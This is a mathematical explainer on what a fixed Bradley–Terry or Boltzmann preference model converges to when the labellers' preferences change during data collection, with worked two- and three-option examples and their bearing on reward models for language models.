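# What a fixed Bradley–Terry or Boltzmann preference model converges to when the preferences behind its data change

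## What maximum likelihood converges to when the preference model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons gives every option a number, called its utility, and turns the difference between two utilities into the probability that a person prefers the first option to the second. Ernst Zermelo introduced the idea in 1929 to rate tournament players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Statisticians have since applied it to sports and taste tests, and AI developers now use it to train language models on human judgments.

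The standard model has one fixed set of utilities, but real preferences shift when people change their minds over months of data collection, new labellers replace old ones, or a company rewrites its labellers' instructions. Fitting the model to all of the data at once then means fitting one set of utilities to choices produced by several. With enough data, the fitted utilities still usually converge to definite values, and the general theory of what those values are goes back to the 1960s.

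### Labels, utilities and log loss

A comparison label records which of two options a person preferred. Write $u_i$ for the utility of option $i$. The Bradley–Terry model is then

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference $u_i - u_j$ is the utility gap, and it equals the log-odds of preferring $i$. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring $i$, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

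An analyst fits the model by finding the utilities that minimize the average log loss, which is the same as maximizing the likelihood. The log loss on one label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the person gave. When the model assigned 73% to $i$, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose $i$ and 1.31 if they chose $j$.

Reward models use the same formula, but they compute utilities with a neural network instead of fitting a separate number for each item. In the usual setup, described by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a person picks one of two responses to the same prompt, and the utility of each response is the network's output $r(\text{prompt}, \text{response})$. Because all responses share the network, it can score responses that nobody has compared. Developers then train a language model to produce responses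 with high scores, so the training rewards whatever the fitted scores represent.

The Boltzmann model covers choices from any number of options. A person facing a set $S$ chooses option $i$ with probability

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{\beta u_k}}.$$

$\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely to be chosen, and when $\beta$ is large the person picks the best option almost every time. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit, or Luce's choice model. It can be derived by assuming that people add independent Gumbel noise to each utility and choose the option with the largest total. With two options the formula reduces to $\sigma(\beta(u_i - u_j))$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with rescaled utilities.

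Labels therefore determine only the product $\beta(u_i - u_j)$. Adding 5 to every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling the utilities while halving $\beta$. Analysts fix the level by convention, for instance by making the utilities sum to zero, and they fix the scale by assuming a value for $\beta$, often 1. If the assumed value is 1 and the actual value is 2, the fitted gaps are twice as large as the real ones. In a reward model, comparisons are normally between responses to the same prompt, so the level is arbitrary for each prompt, and adding any function of the prompt alone to $r$ changes no prediction.

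So if labellers become more careful, and $\beta$ rises while their utilities stay the same, their labels have the same distribution as if their utility gaps had widened instead. From here on, $\beta$ is 1, and a "change in utilities" includes changes in how careful labellers are.

### The pooled distribution

Suppose collection runs over several periods, numbered $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$, and that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly within each. The utilities $u^{(t)}$ that govern period $t$ are its preference state. Let $w_t$ be the period share, the fraction of all labels that comes from period $t$, and let $q_t(i,j)$ be the fraction of that period's labels that concern the pair $i, j$. Now mix all the labels together and discard the dates. In the resulting pool, the pair $i, j$ makes up a fraction

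$$n_{ij} = \sum_t w_t\, q_t(i,j)$$

of the labels, and among those labels $i$ wins with frequency

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_{ij}} \sum_t w_t\, q_t(i,j)\, \sigma\!\left(u^{(t)}_i - u^{(t)}_j\right).$$

These two sets of numbers make up the pooled distribution. If the pairs are compared at the same rates in every period, the $q$ terms cancel and $P_{ij}$ is the share-weighted average of the periods' probabilities. Fang and colleagues list that form as the Bradley–Terry mixture model and call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". Researchers who study these mixtures try to recover the separate components, but the analyst here only fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the mixture.

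That single model generally cannot reproduce the pool, even though each period on its own fits perfectly. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of $i$ over $k$ equal the log-odds of $i$ over $j$ plus those of $j$ over $k$. Pooling averages probabilities, and because the logistic function is curved, the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds, so the pooled log-odds no longer add up this way. The model has only $m-1$ free utilities to match the $m(m-1)/2$ win frequencies in a pool of $m$ options where every pair appears. With two options, there is one utility for one frequency, so the model can always match the data. With ten options, there are nine utilities for 45 frequencies.

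A model is misspecified when no value of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the data. The standard example for Bradley–Terry, which Fang and colleagues also use, is Rock–Paper–Scissors, where preferences are circular, so no set of utilities can reproduce even their order. The model may also be misspecified for a pool of drifting preferences, but this is harder to notice because the ranking is sensible and the probabilities are all only slightly off.

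### From log loss to Kullback–Leibler divergence

Let $\theta$ stand for a candidate set of fitted utilities and write $p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$ for its predictions. Pick one label at random from the pool. It concerns the pair $i, j$ with probability $n_{ij}$, and in that case $i$ wins with probability $P_{ij}$. The expected log loss is therefore

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left[-P_{ij}\log p_{ij} - (1-P_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\right].$$

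Inside the bracket, add and subtract $P_{ij}\log P_{ij} + (1-P_{ij})\log(1-P_{ij})$. The bracket then splits into two parts. The first,

$$H(P_{ij}) = -P_{ij}\log P_{ij} - (1-P_{ij})\log(1-P_{ij}),$$

is the entropy of the label, the loss that remains even for someone who knows the pooled frequencies. It does not contain $\theta$. The second,

$$D(P_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}) = P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{p_{ij}} + (1-P_{ij})\log\frac{1-P_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}},$$

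is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected extra loss from predicting $p_{ij}$ when the true frequency is $P_{ij}$. So

$$L(\theta) = \text{constant} + \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\, D(P_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}),$$

and the utilities that minimize expected log loss are the ones that minimize the weighted KL divergence from the pool to the model.

Like a distance, KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, but it is not symmetric. If the pooled frequency is 50% and the model predicts 1%, the divergence is 1.61, while swapping the two numbers gives 0.64. Giving a probability near zero to an outcome that occurs greatly increases the divergence, so the best-fitting model tends to avoid doing so.

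A Bradley–Terry model predicts which item people will prefer in a given pair, but not which pairs they will be asked to compare. The formula still weights each pair's error by the pair's frequency, $n_{ij}$. Quang Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* derives the large-sample behaviour of conditional likelihoods like this one, both when the conditional model is right and when it is wrong.

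For any fixed $\theta$, the average loss over $N$ labels approaches the expected loss $L(\theta)$ as $N$ grows, by the law of large numbers. If this convergence is sufficiently uniform in $\theta$, the minimizer of the average loss approaches $\theta^*$, the minimizer of $L$. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give this argument, label it heuristic, and describe the result as a "KL-projection" of the true distribution onto the model. Econometricians call $\theta^*$ the pseudo-true parameter and maximum likelihood with a possibly wrong model quasi-maximum likelihood.

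### Berk, Huber, Akaike and White

The first of the four standard references is a Bayesian paper, Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Berk proved that when the truth lies outside the model, the posterior distribution becomes confined, under certain conditions, to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. The set can contain more than one point, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles down within it.

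Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, restates the theorem for a finite set of parameters, where the carrier is the set of KL minimizers among the parameters that the prior allows. Her example can be restated in terms of preferences. People choose the first of two options 2/3 of the time, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the rate is 4/5 and that it is 1/2. In natural logarithms, the KL divergences are about 0.049 and 0.057, so 4/5 is closer. The odds in its favour grow by a factor of roughly $e^{0.008}$ per label on average. Starting from even odds, a typical run of 1,000 labels leaves the learner favouring 4/5 by about 2,700 to one, although the true rate is 2/3.

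Peter Huber gave the non-Bayesian version in 1967. According to White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), Huber built on earlier work by Abraham Wald to find very general conditions under which the maximum likelihood estimator converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong.

Hirotugu Akaike's 1973 paper contributed an interpretation of maximum likelihood more than a proof. Akaike proposed judging an estimate by its expected log-likelihood on fresh data, pointed out that maximizing this is equivalent to minimizing KL divergence from the truth, and argued from the law of large numbers that maximum likelihood does so approximately. The same argument led to the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters when comparing models. In a commentary also titled *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, De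 Leeuw (2011) calls Akaike's work "an ideas paper" and notes that its main theoretical part lacks the usual theorems and proofs. Akaike's setting is also narrower than Berk's or Huber's, since Akaike assumed that the largest model under comparison contains the truth.

White then combined these results in one framework. He asked whether the estimator still converges when the model is wrong, whether the limit means anything, and whether the estimator's behaviour can reveal the error. He showed that the quasi-maximum likelihood estimator converges to the KL minimizer under stated regularity conditions, and that the usual significance tests become invalid and need robust replacements. (A two-page corrigendum followed in 1983.) Textbook treatments such as the Stanford notes cite White for the conditions, though White himself credited Berk and Huber with the earlier consistency results. White also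 warned in his abstract that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". A fit to drifting preferences therefore has a limit, but that limit may not be the quantity we want to estimate.

### What has to hold

The textbook theorem assumes that all observations are independent draws from one distribution. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) says the standard model likewise assumes that the results for any given pair are independent and identically distributed. Labels collected while preferences change are not identically distributed, because the early ones come from one preference state and the later ones from another. This is fairly harmless, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms, and the law of large numbers also covers independent terms with different distributions, so long as no few of them can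 dominate. The average loss then approaches the average of the periods' expected losses, weighted by each period's share of the labels, which is the expected loss on the pooled data. Shalizi, in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, describes the first chapters of White's 1994 book as a careful treatment of dependent and heterogeneous data. Mild dependence, such as between labels that one person gave in one sitting, slows convergence but does not change the limit.

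Fang and colleagues point out that treating the outcomes as independent given the list of comparisons implicitly assumes that the choice of what to compare is unrelated to the utilities. Many collection schemes violate this assumption, for instance by showing people more of the responses that have been winning. The convergence argument can still hold if each answer depends on the past only through the pair shown and the frequencies with which pairs are shown converge.

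Convergence also requires each period's share of the data to settle, and continuing drift can prevent this. Suppose preferences alternate between two states, A and B, and each stretch lasts twice as long as the one before: 1,000 labels under A, 2,000 under B, 4,000 under A, and so on. A's share of the pool is then close to two thirds at the end of each A stretch and close to one third at the end of each B stretch. Because the mix never settles, there is no limiting $\theta^*$. Each sample size $N$ still has a KL minimizer $\theta^*_N$, and the fitted utilities get closer to it as $N$ grows, but $\theta^*_N$ itself keeps oscillating for as long as collection lasts.

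If preferences change once and then stay stable, the old state's share of the data shrinks towards zero and the limit is the new state. This can be slow, since 10,000 labels collected before the change still make up a tenth of the pool when the total reaches 100,000. If the drift never stops, the target can fall further behind current preferences over time. For example, if one pair's utility gap grows by a fixed amount with every label, the gap that minimizes KL divergence for the first $N$ labels grows only like the logarithm of $N$, while the actual gap grows in proportion to $N$.

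The minimizer must also be unique. It is unique when each option has its own utility and the comparisons link all the options, because the expected loss is then a strictly convex function of the gaps between utilities. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that exponential models, which include the logistic model for labels, are also well behaved in the Bayesian case under mild assumptions. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Different weights can give the same scores, which is harmless, but training can also stop at scores that are not the best available. For Bayesian models with infinitely many parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior still concentrates near the KL minimizers.

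Finally, the comparisons have to connect the options. If nobody ever compares anything in one group with anything in another, the labels contain no information about the gap between the groups. Lester Ford gave the condition for a finite sample in 1957, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) restates it. All the estimates are finite if and only if, however the options are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If one group won every comparison with the other, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted gap between them grows, and the fitted probability that the winning group's options are preferred goes to 1.

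The requirement is weaker for the pooled distribution, where the compared pairs only need to form one connected network. This is enough because every preference state with finite utilities gives both items in a comparison some chance of winning, so the pool includes wins in both directions for every pair it contains. Actual samples may be very different from the pooled distribution. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) studies large collections in which some win probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and many pairs are never compared, and derives conditions for the estimate to exist under arbitrary patterns of comparison.

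### The fitted model matches expected wins

The definition of $\theta^*$ as a KL minimizer is exact but hard to picture. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives something more concrete. For one pair, write $d = \theta_i - \theta_j$. The derivative of the bracket in $L(\theta)$ with respect to $d$ is

$$-P_{ij}(1 - \sigma(d)) + (1-P_{ij})\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - P_{ij},$$

which is the model's predicted win rate minus the pooled one. Raising $\theta_i$ raises the gap between $i$ and each of its opponents, so at the minimum the weighted errors over all of $i$'s opponents must cancel:

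$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(\theta^*_i - \theta^*_j) = \sum_j n_{ij}\,P_{ij} \qquad \text{for every option } i.$$

The left side is the expected number of wins for option $i$ under the fitted model, and the right side is the expected number in the pool. Butler and Whelan give the finite-sample version, with observed wins on one side, and credit it to Stephen Fienberg.

The condition constrains only each option's total wins. Suppose option $i$ wins 350 of 500 comparisons with $j$ and 270 of 500 with $k$. Its expected wins under the fitted model must total 620, but they may be split as 330 and 290. The errors on individual pairs do not vanish as the sample grows, and they cancel within each option's total.

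It also follows that $\theta^*$ depends on the pool through two things alone, how often each pair appears and how many comparisons each option wins. Ford's method for computing the estimates makes this visible. In terms of strengths $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}$, it repeatedly replaces each strength by

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j N_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)},$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. Nothing in the update records which opponents $i$ beat, let alone when. Two quite different histories of changing preferences therefore lead to the same fitted utilities whenever they produce the same pair counts and the same win totals. Fang and colleagues mention a related result of Harry Joe's from 1988, that the Bradley–Terry model has the largest total entropy among all tables of win probabilities with given average scores. Of all the tables that agree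 with the pool's win totals, the fit is the one closest to coin flips in that sense.

A reward model matches win counts more loosely, because a network usually cannot change the score of one response without changing others. At the minimum of the loss, the errors $p_{ij} - P_{ij}$ cancel only after weighting by how much each network parameter shifts the score gap between the two responses. In the extreme case where the reward is a coefficient times the length of the response, the fitted model reproduces the average length of the preferred responses in the pool, but it need not give any individual response the right number of wins.

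## Two-period examples with two and three options

When people compare only two options, the fitted utility gap has an exact formula. The fitted model must give each option its expected number of wins, and for an option with a single opponent this means matching the pooled win frequency exactly. Write $d_t$ for the utility gap in period $t$ and $d^*$ for the fitted gap. Then

$$\sigma(d^*) = P, \qquad P = \sum_t w_t\,\sigma(d_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d^* = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

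We find $d^*$ by converting each period's gap to a probability, averaging the probabilities weighted by period share, and converting the result back to a gap. The average gap, $\bar d = \sum_t w_t d_t$, omits both conversions, so it usually differs from $d^*$.

Forecasters choose between the same two calculations when they combine several experts' probabilities. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging the probabilities as linear pooling and averaging their log-odds as logarithmic pooling. Fitting one gap to all the labels pools the periods linearly, whereas $\bar d$ is their logarithmic pool.

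### Three cases with one pair

Suppose labellers choose between a detailed answer and a brief one. During the first half of collection, they favour the detailed answer by a gap of 2, so they choose it 88.1% of the time. The company then rewrites its instructions, and during the second half the labellers are indifferent and choose it 50% of the time. Across the pooled data, they choose the detailed answer 69.0% of the time. The fitted gap is therefore $\log(0.690/0.310) = 0.80$, but the average gap is 1, which would correspond to a frequency of 73.1%.

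Now suppose the gap is +1 in the first half and −1 in the second. The two frequencies are 73.1% and 26.9%, their mean is 50%, and the fitted gap is 0, which is also the average gap. A developer who concluded from this that the labellers were indifferent would be wrong about both periods, because they preferred one option in the first half and the other in the second.

In the third case, the first period supplies 40% of the labels and has a gap of 5, and the second supplies 60% and has a gap of −2. The average gap is $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 2 = +0.8$, which favours the detailed answer. The pooled frequency is $0.4 \times 0.993 + 0.6 \times 0.119 = 0.469$, so the fitted gap is −0.12, which favours the brief one.

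A stronger preference in the first period could not reverse this result. Labellers with a gap of 5 already choose the detailed answer 99.3% of the time, so a larger gap could raise that share by less than one percentage point. If their gap were 50, the average gap would rise to 18.8, but the fitted gap would only move from −0.12 to −0.11.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) describes the same reversal when preferences differ between users and tasks instead of between periods. If each user answers only once for each task, adding users gives a more precise estimate of the average win probability but does not reveal the average gap, which can favor the option that wins less often.

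Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an approximation for how far apart the two calculations are. They also write about different types of people, but the algebra is the same for periods. To second order,

$$P \approx \sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,\mathrm{Var}(d),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(d)$ is the variance of the gap across periods. The second derivative $\sigma''$ is negative for positive gaps and positive for negative ones, so the correction pulls $P$ towards one half. In the first case this works well, giving 68.6% where the exact figure is 69.0%. In the third case the variance is 11.8 and the approximation gives 21%, although the exact figure is 47%. So it is a reasonable guide to small drifts but not to large reversals.

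### What holds for any pair

The fitted gap lies between the smallest and the largest period gap. The logistic function is increasing, so every $\sigma(d_t)$ lies between $\sigma(d_{\min})$ and $\sigma(d_{\max})$, and so does their weighted mean $P$. Converting back to log-odds preserves the order.

We can say more about two periods with equal shares. Write the gaps as $m+h$ and $m-h$, so that $m$ is their average and $h$ is half the difference between them. Substituting these into the formula for the odds $P/(1-P)$ and simplifying gives

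$$e^{d^*} = \frac{e^{m} + \cosh h}{e^{-m} + \cosh h}, \qquad \cosh h = \frac{e^{h}+e^{-h}}{2}.$$

The numerator is larger than the denominator when $m$ is positive, smaller when $m$ is negative, and equal to it when $m$ is zero, so the fitted gap $d^*$ has the same sign as the average gap $m$. When $h = 0$, $\cosh h$ equals 1 and the ratio simplifies to $e^m$, so $d^* = m$. As the periods move apart, $\cosh h$ grows. Adding a larger number to both the numerator and the denominator brings the ratio closer to 1, so $d^*$ is never larger in size than $m$.

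The fitted gap can be far smaller than the average gap. Gaps of 11 and −9 average 1, as in the first case, but the fitted gap is only 0.0002. The fitted model is almost exactly indifferent between the options, even though the preference in each period was nearly certain.

This result does not extend to three equal periods. Gaps of 5, −2 and −2 average +0.33, but the fitted gap is −0.36. The last two periods have the same preferences, so this is in effect a two-period example with shares of one third and two thirds.

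With unequal shares, the fitted gap can differ in sign from the average gap, as in the third case, but only if the better option changes between periods. The logistic function is concave for positive gaps, so if no period has a negative gap, the average probability is at most $\sigma(\bar d)$ and the fitted gap is between 0 and the average gap. Similarly, if no period has a positive gap, the fitted gap is between the average gap and 0.

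When the periods disagree, the fitted gap can also be larger than the average gap. Suppose 90% of the labels come from a period with a gap of 2 and 10% from a period with a gap of −10. The average gap is 0.8, but the fitted gap is 1.34, because the second period's extreme preference lowers the average gap much more than it lowers the win frequency. A suitable reweighting of the periods' gaps still reproduces the fit.

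### Why one pair always fits

With a single pair, the model has one gap to match one frequency, so it is never misspecified, even when preferences have reversed completely.

Although the model fits the pooled data perfectly, it predicts less well than a model that uses the dates. In the first case, the fitted model's expected log loss is 0.62 per label, which is equal to the entropy of the pooled labels. A model with a separate gap for each period would have an expected loss of 0.53. The analyst gave up that improvement by discarding the dates, and can't tell this from the quality of the fit.

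The argument also assumes that the model can assign the two options different utilities. A reward model can't do this when its network represents two responses identically. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which each response has two features but the model uses only the first. Two responses share that feature, so the model has to predict that each is preferred to the other 50% of the time, although the pooled frequency for one of them is one third.

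### Three options

The three-option example adds a third answer. A is the most detailed answer, B is the medium one and C is the brief one. Their utilities are 4, 2 and 0 in the first period, and the labellers are indifferent among all three in the second. Each period supplies half of the labels, and in each period the labellers compare all three pairs equally often.

The A–B and B–C pairs each have gaps of 2 and 0, as in the first case, so each has pooled log-odds of 0.80. The A–C pair has gaps of 4 and 0, which give frequencies of 98.2% and 50%. Its pooled frequency is 74.1%, with log-odds of 1.05.

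In a Bradley–Terry model, the A–C gap must equal the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, which here is 1.60, so no set of utilities can produce log-odds of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. The pooled A–C log-odds fall short of 1.60 because half of the labels are coin flips, so no pooled frequency can exceed 75%, or log-odds of 1.10. A first-period gap of 2 already gives pooled log-odds of 0.80, and doubling the gap to 4 raises them only to 1.05.

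Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, also derive the matching condition that the fit satisfies when the compared pairs are chosen uniformly. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. One of their examples is a model that ignores the date of each comparison.

The condition is easy to solve here because the pool is symmetric. Exchanging A with C and reversing every answer leaves all the pooled frequencies unchanged, so the fitted A–B and B–C gaps must be equal. Call this common gap $g$. The A–C gap is then $2g$, and A's expected wins match when

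$$\sigma(g) + \sigma(2g) = 0.690 + 0.741 = 1.431.$$

The left side increases with $g$, from 1.414 at $g = 0.60$ to 1.443 at $g = 0.65$, and reaches 1.431 at about $g = 0.63$. C's condition is the mirror image of A's. B's condition holds for any $g$ because B's expected wins against A and C add up to one per pair of comparisons, both in the model and in the pool.

| Pair | Average gap | Pooled log-odds | Fitted gap | Pooled frequency | Fitted frequency |
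|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| A over C | 2 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 74.1% | 77.9% |

In the pooled data, A wins 690 of 1,000 comparisons against B and 741 of 1,000 against C. The fitted model predicts 652 and 779. Both totals are 1,431, so the model matches A's total wins even though its predicted win rate against each opponent is off by nearly four percentage points.

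Adding C lowers the fitted A–B gap from 0.80 to 0.63, even though the A–B labels are the same as in the first case. If one set of utilities had produced all the labels, the fit would recover the true A–B gap in the large-sample limit, whichever other options people compared. Here the A–C frequency is too low for the adjacent gaps to be 0.80 each, so the fit lowers those two gaps and raises the A–C gap above its pooled log-odds. The size of these adjustments depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare different pairs at different times, even the pooled frequencies change.

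Making the first period's preferences stronger does not bring the fit much closer to them. Suppose the first period's labellers always choose A over B, B over C and A over C. All three pooled frequencies are then 75%, and solving the condition again gives fitted gaps of only 0.76 between A and B, 0.76 between B and C, and 1.51 between A and C. The fit keeps the first period's ranking, but the sizes of the gaps mostly reflect the second period's coin flips.

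### When a mixture leaves the Bradley–Terry family

Shirali and colleagues prove in general that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be one. Their proof multiplies probabilities around a cycle of three options. In any Bradley–Terry model,

$$P_{AB}\,P_{BC}\,P_{CA} = P_{AC}\,P_{CB}\,P_{BA},$$

because both products have the same numerator, $e^{u_A+u_B+u_C}$, and the same denominator. Averaging two models first and multiplying afterwards generally breaks the equality. In the pool above, the left side is 0.123 and the right side is 0.071.

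Their own example is an equal mixture of the utilities (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). Only one utility changes, by one unit, and the ranking stays the same. The mixture still falls slightly outside the Bradley–Terry family, because the log-odds of the two adjacent pairs add up to 2.42 while those of the outer pair are 2.40. A developer would find it very hard to notice such a small discrepancy in actual labels.

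Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give an exact condition for pairwise probabilities to fit the model. Each option must have a positive number such that the odds of preferring one option to another equal the ratio of their numbers. In the three-option pool, the odds are 2.23 for A over B and 2.23 for B over C, so the odds for A over C would have to be $2.23^2 = 4.97$. They are actually 2.86, so the pool does not meet the condition.

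Some mixtures do satisfy the condition. If the utilities are (4, 2, 0) for half of the labels and (0, 2, 4) for the other half, every pooled frequency is 50%, and a model with three equal utilities fits exactly. A mixture also satisfies it if B and C are tied in every period and only A's utility changes. A then has the same pooled log-odds against B as against C, and the pooled log-odds of B over C are zero, so the condition holds. A good fit is therefore not evidence that preferences stayed constant.

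Preferences don't have to be circular to fall outside the family, either. The pool of (4, 2, 0) and indifference ranks A above B above C, with A over C the strongest preference. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a linear part, which a set of utilities can produce, and a cyclic part. Preferences with a cyclic part are still transitive if the linear part is large enough. For the pooled log-odds here, the linear part has gaps of 0.62, 0.62 and 1.24, and the cyclic part is 0.18 for A over B, B over C and C over A. The linear gaps are close to the fitted ones but not identical, because the split weights equal errors in log-odds equally, whereas maximum likelihood minimizes KL divergence.

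The three-option fit's excess log loss, which is its KL divergence from the pool, is only about 0.0035 per label. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on such losses that grows with the square of the "cycle sum", the amount by which the log-odds around three options fail to cancel. Here the cycle sum is $0.80 + 0.80 - 1.05 = 0.55$. Their bound assumes that the model's predictions are no more extreme than the pooled frequencies. The best fit violates this assumption, since it predicts 77.9% for A over C where the pool has 74.1%. The bound still happens to hold in this example, and its value is about a third of the actual loss.

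More data does not remove the mismatch. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by perturbing a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no utilities could reproduce them, while keeping the KL-minimizing scores the same. They then trained small neural networks on simulated comparisons from both versions. With 131,072 comparisons, the networks came about equally close to those scores, which ranged between −1 and 1, with a typical error of about 0.10 on the original data and 0.07 on the perturbed data. However, their predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the original data and 6.6 points on the perturbed data.

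## The view that the limit is the best fixed summary of the labels

More labels bring the fitted utilities closer to $\theta^*$, but $\theta^*$ need not match anyone's preferences. In the three-option example, no labeller in either period had the fitted gaps of 0.63 and 1.26. On the most modest view of the limit, the fitted utilities describe the pooled labels, much as a straight line can describe a curved trend, and not what any labeller wanted.

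The argument for this view is that $\theta^*$ minimizes expected log loss on the pool, so no other set of utilities predicts the pooled labels better by that measure. This holds however the preferences changed, and whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds within each period.

The table compares several sets of utilities on the three-option pool, where half of the labels come from people with utilities of 4, 2 and 0, and half from people who are indifferent. For each set, it gives the extra log loss per label relative to predicting the pooled frequencies exactly.

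| Utilities of A, B and C | Origin | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26, 0.63, 0 | Fitted to the pool | 0.0035 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Average of the two periods | 0.027 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Second period | 0.090 |
| 4, 2, 0 | First period | 0.246 |

The first period's utilities do worst because they give C a 1.8% chance of beating A, but C wins 26% of their comparisons in the pooled data. The average of the two periods' utilities does nearly eight times worse than the fit.

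This guarantee holds only for labels drawn from the same mix of periods. If collection continues and the labellers stay indifferent, no model will predict the new labels better than utilities of zero, and the fitted utilities will have a loss 0.095 higher per label.

Whether the limit is the best summary also depends on the choice of log loss. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) instead define Bradley–Terry scores by finding, for each prompt, the utilities whose gaps best fit the log-odds of every pair in least squares, then averaging those utilities over prompts. Applied to the three-option pool as a whole, least squares gives an A–B gap of 0.62, compared with 0.63 under log loss. But if the analyst treats the date as part of the prompt, the method averages the utilities of the two periods and gives a gap of 1. Frauen and colleagues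 list these scores as one summary among several, including average win rates, and argue that no ranking method is best by every criterion. They note that many public leaderboards for language models, such as LM Arena, still use the parametric Bradley–Terry model.

### The projection parameter

Heejong Bong and colleagues make the descriptive target explicit in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*. They let the true win probabilities $p_{ij}(t)$ at time $t$ take any form, subject to some smoothness, and define the projection parameter as

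$$\beta^*(t) = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}(t)\, \log\!\left(1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of options. The logarithm is the model's log loss when $i$ beats $j$, so $\beta^*(t)$ is the set of utilities with the lowest expected log loss at time $t$. If a Bradley–Terry model does hold at that moment, $\beta^*(t)$ equals its true utilities. Otherwise there are no true utilities, but the projection parameter still exists as a target for estimation.

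It describes a single moment and weights all pairs equally, whereas $\theta^*$ describes the whole collection period and weights each pair by how often people compared it.

To estimate $\beta^*(t)$, Bong and colleagues weight each label by how close its date is to $t$ and fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the weighted counts. A narrow window uses only labels from around $t$. As the window widens, the weights even out and the estimate approaches the ordinary fit to the undated pool. The pooled fit is therefore one of a range of summaries, and an analyst who keeps the dates can choose how much history to include.

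Their main theorem bounds the largest error in the estimated utilities by

$$48\,M(t)\,\bigl(\delta_h(t) + C h\bigr).$$

Here $h$ is the width of the window, $C$ is a constant, $M(t)$ is $e$ raised to the largest gap in $\beta^*(t)$, and $\delta_h(t)$ measures how unevenly comparisons are spread across pairs of options. The error vanishes only if this unevenness does, because the fit depends on which pairs people compared. The theorem applies only when the bound is below one third. If the largest gap is 2, $M(t)$ is 7.4 and the sum in brackets must be below 0.001. So the theorem establishes what the estimator converges to, but its error bounds are of little practical use. It also assumes that win probabilities change gradually, so it doesn't cover an overnight rewrite of the instructions.

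### Bayesian fits converge to the same kind of point

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use comparisons to personalize a language model. They train several versions of the model, each specialized in one measure of quality, and infer from a person's choices how much that person cares about each measure. They then blend the versions according to the inferred weights. In their choice model, the utility gap is $w \cdot d/\tau$, where $d$ lists the rescaled differences between two responses on the quality measures, $w$ contains the person's weights, and $\tau$ is a temperature that plays the role of $1/\beta$.

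They prove that the posterior concentrates on the one value of $w/\tau$ that minimizes expected log loss, even if the choice model is wrong. The proof assumes that the comparisons are independent draws from a single distribution, that $d$ varies enough to tell the weights apart, that the prior excludes no region, and that a minimizer exists. The minimizer is unique because the loss is strictly convex in $w/\tau$.

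A narrow posterior therefore shows that the data determine the summary precisely, but it doesn't show that the model is right. In the example with gaps of 2 and 0, a Bayesian with 10,000 labels would be confident that the gap is about 0.80, give or take 0.02, although no labeller had that gap.

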